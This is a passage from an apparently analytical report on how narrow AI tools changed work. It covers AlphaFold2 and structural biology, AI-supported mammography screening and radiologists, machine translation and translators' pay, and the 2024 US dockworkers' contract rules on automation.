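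The 16% rise in papers per unsolved protein is relative to solved proteins. In Hill and Stein's estimates, the number of papers per solved protein fell to about 61% of its earlier level, while the number per unsolved protein fell to about 71%, and 0.71 divided by 0.61 is 1.16. Both numbers probably fell because curators had not yet caught up with recent papers. The result therefore shows that attention moved towards unsolved proteins, which Hill and Stein call a "floodlight" effect, but it can't show whether biologists did more research in total.

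Hill and Stein looked for evidence that AlphaFold2, and not something else, had drawn scientists to unsolved proteins around 2021. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. The effect also held, though it shrank to between 7 and 17%, under a much looser definition that counted a protein as solved if a laboratory had worked out the structure of any relative sharing 30% of its sequence.

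DeepMind published no predictions for proteins shorter than about 15 residues, so Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just above that cut-off with those just below it. Research on the longer ones grew far more, by a factor of about 14 on average. But the estimate for 2024 alone could be anything from 2 to 200, so it supports the direction of the main result and is of almost no use for estimating its size.

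### Early drug research

Laboratories usually start the search for a new drug by testing whether small molecules bind to a protein involved in a disease. ChEMBL, a public database, holds millions of these test results. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using ChEMBL data and found no detectable rise in tests on the previously unsolved proteins.

The lack of a detectable rise doesn't rule one out. The central estimate is an increase of about 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, which easily includes an effect as large as the one on basic research. Drug companies also do many of these tests in private, and ChEMBL misses most of what they don't publish.

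If there really was little effect, Hill and Stein think the reason is that a structure alone gives chemists too little information. Before chemists test thousands of molecules against a protein, they want to know what it does and whether blocking it would help a patient, and that takes years of work in cells and animals. The recent growth in disease research on proteins with newly predicted structures suggests that some of this work is under way. Hill and Stein doubt that laboratories had already solved the structures that matter for medicine. They cite an estimate from a US National Institutes of Health programme that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

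Even if AlphaFold had quickly led to a new drug, that drug would barely show up yet. Crystallographers published the structure of an essential HIV enzyme in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug that blocks it in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast, and regulators had shortened their reviews because of the emergency.

Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes a study of patents, clinical articles and disease research that built on AlphaFold2. The study found benefits, but the overall impact on applied work was "moderate and mixed".

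Hill goes further in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), saying that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would have no meaningful effect on its pace. This is plausible because the other slow steps would remain, but his data are too noisy and too early to establish it. They are also a poor guide to what a collection of narrow tools, one for each slow step, could do.

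### Familiar proteins or new ones

The floodlight effect concerns scientists who use structures. Studies disagree on whether the laboratories that solve structures also moved into new areas.

Mohnen and Gans use the fact that AlphaFold2 was much more useful for some proteins than for others. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured coverage, the share of the protein's residues that AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and tested whether deposits grew more after the release for proteins with higher coverage. They control for permanent differences between proteins and for changes that affected all proteins in a given year. AlphaFold2 does best on proteins with many known relatives, which scientists might have favoured anyway, so Mohnen and Gans also let proteins with different histories follow different trends.

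In the June 2026 version of the paper, full coverage raised the number of deposits on a protein by 41%. Follow-up deposits (further structures of proteins already in the archive) rose by 64%, but the number of first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. When laboratories solved a protein for the first time, they increasingly chose one close to proteins others had already solved. Structures with novel folds (overall shapes new to the archive) became less common.

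Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A prediction makes an experiment less valuable if the experiment would only have found the same basic shape, but cheaper if the team can use that shape to learn something AlphaFold2 could not predict, such as how the protein changes form or holds a drug. The number of follow-up structures of these kinds grew most. AlphaFold2 took over much of the task of finding a protein's basic shape and raised demand for the work that comes after it.

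They also see a risk to the Protein Data Bank, the archive that AlphaFold2 learned from and its successors will use too. If AlphaFold2 makes familiar proteins more attractive to study, the archive could grow quickly and still become less varied than future systems need. Laboratories have little reason to consider this, because a team that solves the structure of a very unusual protein pays for the experiment, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model. Anyone who wants more tools like AlphaFold therefore has a reason to pay laboratories to study unusual proteins.

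Sun and colleagues found a more encouraging result in 245,396 experimental structures. They grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the share of each project's structures that were novel was falling by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued.

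The change appeared mostly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence. Papers that cite AlphaFold2 also studied 38% more novel proteins than papers that don't, but this does not by itself show that AlphaFold2 influenced the choice of protein. Crystallographers most need a prediction when a protein has no solved relative, so papers on novel proteins would cite AlphaFold2 more often anyway.

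### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, even though all of them use the Protein Data Bank.

| Study | What it compares | Result for experiments | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Total deposits before and after July 2021 | Almost unchanged | Not an outcome in their count of deposits |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less confident predictions, before and after the release | 41% more deposits at full coverage, with no rise in first structures | A protein's first structure, its distance from solved relatives, and its fold |
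| Sun and colleagues | The novel share of projects against its earlier trend | Decline halted | No earlier structure in a group sharing 70% of its sequence |

The total can stay flat despite the 41% rise because the rise compares proteins that have good predictions with the rest. For example, laboratories might deposit 100 structures a year, 80 of them for proteins with good predictions and 20 for the rest. If the split changes to 85 and 15, the total stays the same, but the first group grows by about 6% and the second shrinks by 25%. The first group has then grown by about 42% relative to the second. Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold2 increased experimental activity, but this follows only if it had little effect on work on poorly predicted proteins. If laboratories instead moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, the 41% estimate includes that shift.

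Hill and Stein also counted a batch of near-identical structures as one, which may explain part of the difference. A team produces such a batch when it solves the same protein with fifty different compounds attached, the kind of follow-up work that Mohnen and Gans found to be growing. This way of counting is probably not the main reason for the difference, because Hill and Stein got a similar picture when they left every batch in.

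The two papers use different baselines for novelty. Sun and colleagues compare the novel share with a falling trend, so a share that stays level counts as a gain. Whether it is a gain depends on how long the share would have kept falling without AlphaFold2. They extend the trend as a straight line, which cannot continue indefinitely because a share cannot fall below zero.

The two papers also define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues count a protein that shares half its sequence with a solved one as novel, while Mohnen and Gans would consider it fairly close to what is known. Proteins with quite different sequences can also have the same fold, so laboratories could be solving more proteins that are new by sequence while finding fewer new folds.

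Some conflict remains despite these differences. Among well-predicted proteins, Sun and colleagues find a shift towards novelty, while Mohnen and Gans find no rise in first structures. Mohnen and Gans have stricter measures and better controls for testing whether laboratories are exploring truly unfamiliar proteins, so their pessimism deserves somewhat more weight.

The evidence on research that uses structures is more consistent. Sun and colleagues identified 248,191 papers that draw on structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers dealing with genes whose protein structures nobody had solved was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. They got almost the same figure when they used papers that do not rely on structures as a control group. This supports Hill and Stein's floodlight account with different data and a different definition of the research AlphaFold reached.

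### Who gained and who moved away

A stable total can hide changes for individual scientists. Hill and Stein describe two other working papers from 2026 that looked for them.

Jerry Qian, in *AI in the Lab*, found that experimental structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well, especially where few other scientists needed the structure. Hill and Stein saw almost no such shift on average. They note that Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, and changes within a class can disappear from an average over the whole field. His result also fits with the growth in follow-up work, since a laboratory has a reason to do more experiments on a well-predicted protein if other scientists want to know how it binds a drug. If nobody needs that detail, the prediction may be enough and the laboratory can move to other proteins. AlphaFold2 would then have replaced some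 experiments, though the people who did them found others to do.

Zhengyi Yu's study of scientists' careers, *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, and that its arrival widened the citation gap between more-cited and less-cited researchers. The tool was free, but scientists who were already ahead benefited more from it, possibly because they had better equipment, more staff or more half-finished problems that a prediction could help solve.

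Yu's result is also a reason for caution about studies that compare AlphaFold2's users with everyone else. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, an online review of the evidence, reports that users deposited 45 to 49% more structures than matched non-users. If the most productive laboratories adopted the tool first, some of that gap would have existed without it. Matching can correct for measurable differences, such as past output, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a good idea that a team was about to try.

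### The scientists who predicted structures

AlphaFold2 automated the prediction of protein structures from sequences, a task related to crystallographers' work and identical to that of some computational biologists. In 2020 DeepMind did it far better than any of these computational biologists, so they are the most likely to lose out.

Their laboratories had begun to adjust before then. Gabriel Cavalli, in a 2024 working paper that Hill and Stein cite, studied how academic prediction laboratories responded to the first AlphaFold in 2018. Laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists, because the task was becoming a machine-learning problem. That was good for computer scientists who wanted to work on proteins, but probably less good for biologists with years of experience in older methods, whose expertise had lost value even if their laboratory kept growing.

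AlphaFold2 also left many related problems open, as John Moult of CASP told Randolph in *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Academic groups have copied and extended AlphaFold's methods, so prediction specialists who could learn them had plenty to work on.

Ben-Tal (2026), in *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules*, describes the field as thriving. He thinks it made more progress in the last five years than in the previous fifty, and machine learning has become markedly more common in the papers published in his section of the journal. But he also takes seriously the possibility that "general AI will take over" and do all of science without people. Specialists in prediction could keep working after AlphaFold2 by moving to the next unsolved problem, but that future would leave them none to move to.

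The best-documented careers are those of the people who built AlphaFold. Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, though the database and the prediction server remain open. Some members moved to other projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs. Jumper left for Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose model Claude. Moult was not surprised. He said DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly show success and, having succeeded, wanted another.

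*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, relays a *Financial Times* report that almost a quarter of the AlphaFold paper's full-time core authors have left Google. Others now work on enzymes, genomics, nuclear fusion or research agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Before Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler went to Anthropic, Google had moved both to a team that improves AI's ability to write code. Google's Pushmeet Kohli replied that the science teams had widened their work without changing direction.

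Several of the scientists who built AlphaFold, the campaigners' favourite narrow tool, now work on general-purpose systems. Automation has hardly harmed them, since employers compete to hire them. But a government that wanted more tools like AlphaFold would have to win such people back or train others.

### When a tool does the neighbouring tasks too

Structural biologists kept working after 2021 largely because AlphaFold2 did only part of their work. It predicted a likely shape for a protein, so they could spend their time on what it left out, such as the protein's other shapes and how it binds a drug, and other scientists wanted those answers. The growth in follow-up structures that Mohnen and Gans measured came from this remaining work.

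AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic's newer system have begun to predict some of the same things. If their predictions become reliable, laboratories will lose part of the work that expanded after AlphaFold2 and will have to find new questions the models can't answer. They may well find them, as they did the first time, but the record of AlphaFold2 gives no way to estimate how many times a field can do this.

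General-purpose models make the prospect harder to judge because they help with many stages at once. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, 15 million interactions with Gemini, and a survey of over 600 scientists. They found that scientists use general models for analysis, coding and drafting papers, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field. The surveyed scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time into more research.

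So far, scientists seem to be using general models much as crystallographers used AlphaFold2, to get more research done. Google employees led the study and the savings are the scientists' own estimates, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The respondents also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In much of biology, testing a hypothesis requires laboratory work, such as making a protein or growing cells. As long as that work needs people, faster analysis can increase the demand for them. A system that could also plan the experiments and run them with robots, which AlphaFold2 never came close to doing, would remove this source of demand.

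## Radiology and translation: two occupations after narrow tools arrived

Structural biologists kept their work after AlphaFold2, but predicting structures was never most of it. Radiologists and translators are a harder test, because engineers aimed narrow systems at the task each occupation is best known for. Radiologists interpret medical images, and AI tools can now find abnormalities in those images, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue. Translators have competed with Google Translate since 2006. Radiologists have since become scarcer and better paid, while translators have lost pay and, more recently, jobs, so a tool's narrowness can't explain both outcomes.

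### Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most.

Ten years after Hinton predicted that radiologists would become obsolete, American employers can't find enough of them. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then, economist Christoph Herpfer says in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he expects radiologists to work alongside AI.

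These figures refute the forecast that the occupation would soon disappear, but they don't show that AI helped radiologists. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so they would have needed more scans anyway. Training a radiologist also takes many years, so the headcount responds slowly to changes in demand. Pay and vacancies are better signals of demand, and both are high, but nobody can observe how high they would be if hospitals had not bought the software.

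### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on how AI affects radiologists' work comes from breast screening, in which healthy women have X-rays called mammograms to catch cancer early. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently. In Germany, radiologists interpret hundreds of these images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Breast screening was an obvious place to try AI because the work is repetitive and screening programmes are short of radiologists.

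The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI-supported screening within Sweden's national programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The women attended four sites in south-west Sweden, according to an earlier paper from the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists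 spot suspicious areas.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, brings together the results from the trial's three main papers:

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
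| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and had 44.2% less reading to do. Double reading takes two readings per woman, and the trial always kept at least one, so the software could at most have halved the work. If the 44.2% refers to the number of readings, about 12% of examinations still went to two radiologists.

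Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They matter because radiologists could detect more cancers overall while also missing more of the dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. They estimated a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

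The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, though only longer follow-up can confirm it. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, so a clinic with junior staff might do worse.

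Even with those gaps, this is much stronger evidence of safety than most automation gets. The researchers registered the trial in advance, randomised over 100,000 people and published results that others can try to reproduce. But they tested only one product, and at least one radiologist looked at every image, so their results can't justify removing that radiologist.

### What the tools leave to radiologists

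Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures, such as guiding an instrument through a blood vessel. Herpfer argues that when software speeds up reading and report-writing, radiologists spend the time saved on these other tasks. They have plenty of work to fill that time, because scan volumes are rising and staff are short, as the physician Phillip Koo told Diagnostic Imaging in *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology* (2026).

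Part of the work left to people is checking the AI's output, and they may get worse at it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In a study of colonoscopy, doctors who had got used to AI found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. That study only compared before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. Kay Wu raises the same worry about trainees in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026). She writes that CT and MRI gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can begin to do the interpreting, and that a doctor who never learned a task can't tell when the AI has got it wrong.

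Beginners may also find it harder to enter imaging. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggest that AI is absorbing the routine work on which newcomers once learned. They run training programmes and give no figures for this, so it remains a hypothesis. Their figures are for radiologic technologists, who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than O'Donnell and Jones would expect for a labour market of its size.

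A narrow tool can also work without a specialist. Sánchez cites a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of a system that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease. The system correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets agreed with the American drug regulator, and no specialist checked its readings. The system is as narrow as AlphaFold2, but it replaces the specialist's reading because its developers designed it to work alone, whereas the Swedish researchers chose to keep a radiologist in every case.

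Breast radiologists have more reason than most to watch that choice. If AI cut the time spent reading mammograms by 44%, a general radiologist who spends 30% of the week on them would get back 13% of the week, while a breast specialist who spends 80% on them would get back 35%. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, warned in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026) that pay for specialists like her could change greatly, because many employers now pay them mainly by volume of work.

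### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

Google Translate performed translators' central task from the start, but for years its output was so poor that few people saw it as a rival. The number of American translators and interpreters grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, according to official figures cited by Michigan Public (2024). This growth doesn't rule out work lost to machine translation, because the occupation might otherwise have grown faster.

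Pedro Llanos-Paredes and Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) tried to measure that missing growth. They divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and measured each market's exposure to Google Translate by how much people there searched for it. They then tested whether translator employment did worse after 2010, when Google released the app, in places where people took it up more.

In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Employers in areas where machine translation was widely used also advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, although the decline was smaller in IT and engineering.

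Cities where people search for Google Translate may differ from other cities in ways that also affect translators, such as how many immigrants they attract. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts use of the tool but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Both methods supported the main result.

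In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes relays an objection from Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company Bureau Works, that searches don't reflect how companies buy translation. Fairman sells to the industry and has an interest in the answer, but he has a point, because some searches come from people who would never have hired a translator, such as tourists reading menus. Noise of that kind would usually hide an effect rather than create one. A bigger problem is that a firm in Ohio can hire a translator in Texas, so the comparison between cities would miss some of the lost work. The national total of 28,000 is therefore less certain than the direction of the effect.

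Evidence from job advertisements looks rather different. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper, tracks vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, and Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* reports little variation in the number of postings over a similar period. But many translators freelance through agencies and online platforms, where customers can stop buying without any vacancy disappearing.

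Freelance translators did lose work after Google Translate switched to a much better neural network system in 2016 and 2017, at first for only some languages. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?* uses this staggered rollout as a natural experiment on a large freelancing platform, and finds a considerable drop in translation jobs for the languages the new system covered. The drop was larger for standardised texts than for creative ones. This happened five years before ChatGPT, so a narrow system was enough to replace paid human work.

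### Translators since ChatGPT

General-purpose models seem to have turned slow growth into decline. The number of translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026). Translators' share of employee jobs in the United States is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is below the economy-wide average for the first time.

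It is hard to say how much of this is due to general-purpose models. The fall in American employment began about five years ago, before ChatGPT existed, so older software or something else, such as the pandemic, must account for some of it. The marketplace figures fit the timing of ChatGPT better, but a simple count can't rule out a general slump in online work. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research that can, including a study of Upwork, a freelancing site, that compared freelancers in the most exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones and found that demand fell in the exposed group.

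Many translation agencies no longer pay people to translate from scratch. They run the text through a machine and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a job known as post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. Another translator said that agencies in her field had halved their rates per word.

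Some translators say that post-editing done properly is slower than translating, because they have to check the machine's version against the original line by line. Čermoch called what was left of his job "boring and bland and lifeless". These accounts come from interviews with a few people, and not all translators are doing badly. In a survey of 114 Belgian translators, reported in The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, just over a third earned less in 2024 than in 2023 and just under a third earned more.

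An industry study cited in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (Fan, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, found that machines alone now complete nearly 30% of translation tasks in China, and that about 40% go through post-editing. The translation industry's output fell in 2025, though official statistics leave out the technology companies that have started selling AI translation. The number of people working as translators still grew by 0.9% a year.

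Interpreters, who translate speech, have so far had more protection, but they still face pressure at work. In Gabriel Thompson's *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (2026), staff at the American company LanguageLine describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

### Expert tasks and routine tasks

In *Expertise* (2025), the labour economists David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a theory that explains much of the contrast. The standard task model measures how much of a job a machine takes over, but they argue that it also matters which part. Every job combines tasks that need special training with tasks that most people could do, and a worker must be able to do all the ones that machines don't. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Pay falls if a machine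 takes over the expert tasks, because more people then qualify.

Their own example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them more of the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers took over inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left them counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

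Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the words in each task's official description, assuming that rare words tied to one field, such as engineering, mark specialised work. They then compared the task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work in radiology. In a ten-hour day, a radiologist spends four hours on clear-cut scans, worth $100 an hour to the hospital, and six on difficult cases, worth $300 an hour. The average hour is worth $220. If software takes over the clear-cut scans and difficult cases fill the freed time, the average rises to $300, and everyone entering the job must be able to handle difficult cases.

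A translator, by contrast, might spend seven hours out of ten working out how to express the meaning in another language, which is worth $50 an hour, and three checking and formatting, which is worth $20 an hour. The average is $41. If software takes over the first part, the remaining work is worth $20 an hour, and people who could not have written the translation can apply to correct it. The Financial Times describes a very similar pattern, in which experienced translators refuse post-editing and less skilled people replace them.

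The theory fits translators' pay better than their employment. Automating the expert part of a job should bring more people into it, as it did for inventory clerks, yet the number of American translators has fallen. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lose tasks overall tend to shrink. This may explain the fall, since companies are starting to use machine translations with no human check, which leaves no job for a less expert person to enter.

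The theory also assumes that the remaining tasks are easier. Translators who find post-editing harder than translating would dispute that, and for a contract or a medical leaflet they are surely right. Their pay falls because many customers will accept a careless check, though those at the top of the market won't. The review of freelancing studies found that the jobs remaining in exposed categories, which include writing and programming as well as translation, tended to be more complex and better paid. Machine translation may therefore be splitting the occupation, with a small expert group doing well while pay falls for the rest.

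### Responsibility and demand

The law gives radiologists a protection that most translators lack. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis that an AI system missed. A hospital that dropped its radiologists would lose revenue and take on a legal risk it can't measure. The payment rule can hold even if the software becomes better than the doctor, so radiologists' current prosperity is weak evidence of how good the software is.

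Anyone can publish a machine translation, and errors in subtitles rarely lead to lawsuits. Customers still pay for human translators where mistakes have serious consequences. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* gives law and medicine as examples.

Neither radiologists nor translators voted on the tools. Radiologists at least have a payment rule that a government would have to change in public. Translators could only refuse post-editing individually, and agencies gave the work to someone else, so withholding their consent could not stop the change.

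The two occupations also differ in what happens when the work gets cheaper. In screening, a 44.2% cut in reading means that the number of mammograms must rise by 79% to keep radiologists' hours the same. Guidelines now also recommend screening women from age 40 or 45 to 49 and from 70 to 74, which would add 10 or 15 years to a programme that covers the 20 years from 50 to 69. If the age groups are about the same size, the programme would grow by 50 to 75%, which would replace most of the lost hours.

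Demand for translation responds to price as well. When post-editing was newer, Slow Boring put its price about 40% below that of ordinary human translation and said that customers were translating more documents as a result. At that discount, volume would have to rise by 67% to keep total spending level. Frey reports that the American industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, but consumer prices rose faster over those years.

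Much of the extra demand for translation also never reaches a translator. When translation is free, people translate web pages, messages and menus that they would never have paid for, and they gain a great deal from it. Radiology differs because a doctor has to read every extra mammogram. If Medicare started paying for scans that no doctor had read, more scans would no longer guarantee more work for radiologists.

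## Dockworkers and screenwriters: agreeing on automation by contract

Unlike translators, American dockworkers and screenwriters can refuse automation together, because each group has a union that bargains for everyone and can call a strike. Both unions have used this power to win written rules on automation. Their members voted on the contracts and could have rejected them, so the contracts come closer to real consent than anything that happened in radiology or translation.

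### The port strike of 2024

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States. In October 2024 its members went on strike for three days against the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines and terminal operators. They returned to work after the employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, taking top hourly pay from $39 to $63. Fortune (2025) reported that the truce depended on reaching a deal about automation by 15 January.

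The ILA declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The employers argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The two sides settled a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of voting union members approved the contract in February 2025, according to Schuler's (2025) *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark Labor*. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports until September 2030, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

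### What the port contract allows

Article XI of USMX's *Master Contract* treats equipment differently depending on how much of the work a person still does:

- Employers may not use fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, even though a person would control them.
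- They may install new yard cranes, which stack containers on land, and run them remotely. An operator must control the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks, with at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving both at once.
- They may introduce minor technology that leaves staffing, job functions and hours alone, if the union's and the employers' representatives both agree. The representatives have 15 days to decide.

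The ban on full automation might protect very few jobs by itself, because one person supervising twenty driverless trucks would arguably count as human interaction and so fall outside the definition. The ban was not a new concession either. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* says the union "holds on to existing contract language" on this point. The minimum of one operator per crane is harder to evade.

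All other new technology has to go through an approval process:

1. Before buying anything, the employer writes to the local union and to a joint committee with three members from each side. The letter must describe the technology's effects on safety and productivity, the staffing it needs, and any new work it will create.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. They can try the technology out for up to 30 days in that time.
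3. If they fail to agree, the joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration, and the ruling binds both sides.

A dispute that ran to every deadline would take 210 days, plus the time for arbitration. The union can therefore delay most new technology and bargain over it, but can't veto it. An arbitrator could approve a system even if every dockworker in the port opposed it. Once a system is running, the union can demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. An employer that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

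Employers agree in the dockworkers' contract to "protect the Master Contract workforce" until 2030, but Article XI sets no number of jobs, and the model letter in an appendix lets an employer state that a system will create no new work. The contract therefore promises less than ILA president Harold Daggett claimed when he called the result "full protection against automation" in the union's announcement, *International Longshoremen’s Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year*. It also promises less than an anonymous source's claim to Fortune that ports would have to hire new workers when they brought in new technology.

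The same contract preserves a much older arrangement for shipping containers, which did away with much of the work of loading cargo by hand. In 1960 a board of arbitrators set a payment for every ton in containers that non-union workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The shipping lines still pay that royalty, now $1 a ton, along with others that the industry added later. The money tops up dockworkers' wages and helps pay for their health care, so union members have had a share of the savings from containers for more than sixty years.

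### How well automated ports work

Employers have a fairly good case that automation improves safety. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other stakeholders for a March 2024 report, and they generally agreed that automation can make workers safer by keeping them away from heavy machinery. One operator used to have two or three injuries a month, and some past injuries had been fatal. It had none in the months after it adopted automated yard cranes. But the people consulted for UCLA Labor Center (2023) broadly agreed that automation could also create immediate safety risks. Both reports rely on what people in the industry told researchers, so neither settles the question as a comparison of injury rates across many terminals could.

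Automation's effect on productivity is more doubtful. Nacht and Henry (2022) found that the two automated container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach had at times handled containers more than twice as fast as the other 11. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents West Coast port employers, published the study. Most of GAO's interviewees also thought automation could raise capacity, partly because automated cranes can stack containers closer together. But two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, and the UCLA researchers found little evidence anywhere that large-scale automation had paid for itself.

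Rotterdam and Singapore may be poor models for American ports. The foreign ports that GAO examined handle more cargo, which spreads the cost of the equipment, and move more of it from ship to ship, which is simpler than loading trucks and trains. One stakeholder estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 million standard containers a year to justify the investment, more than most American ports handle. Simpler technology, such as gates that read a truck's details automatically, had a better record, and all ten of the largest American ports already use some of it. The contract bans heavy equipment that has had mixed results and leaves the more reliable improvements open to negotiation, so the ports probably lose less than one would expect from a ban.

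The two sides have conflicting evidence on jobs. Nacht and Henry found that automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach had added work for dockworkers between 2015 and 2021. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the West Coast dockworkers' union found that automation had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 650. Both could be right, since the ports handled record amounts of cargo during the pandemic, and total work could have grown even if each container needed less of it.

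Caltrans, California's transport department, also found mixed evidence in its review, but noted that the successful cases involved early talks with workers, retraining and enforceable transition terms. The ILA's approval process provides for all three.

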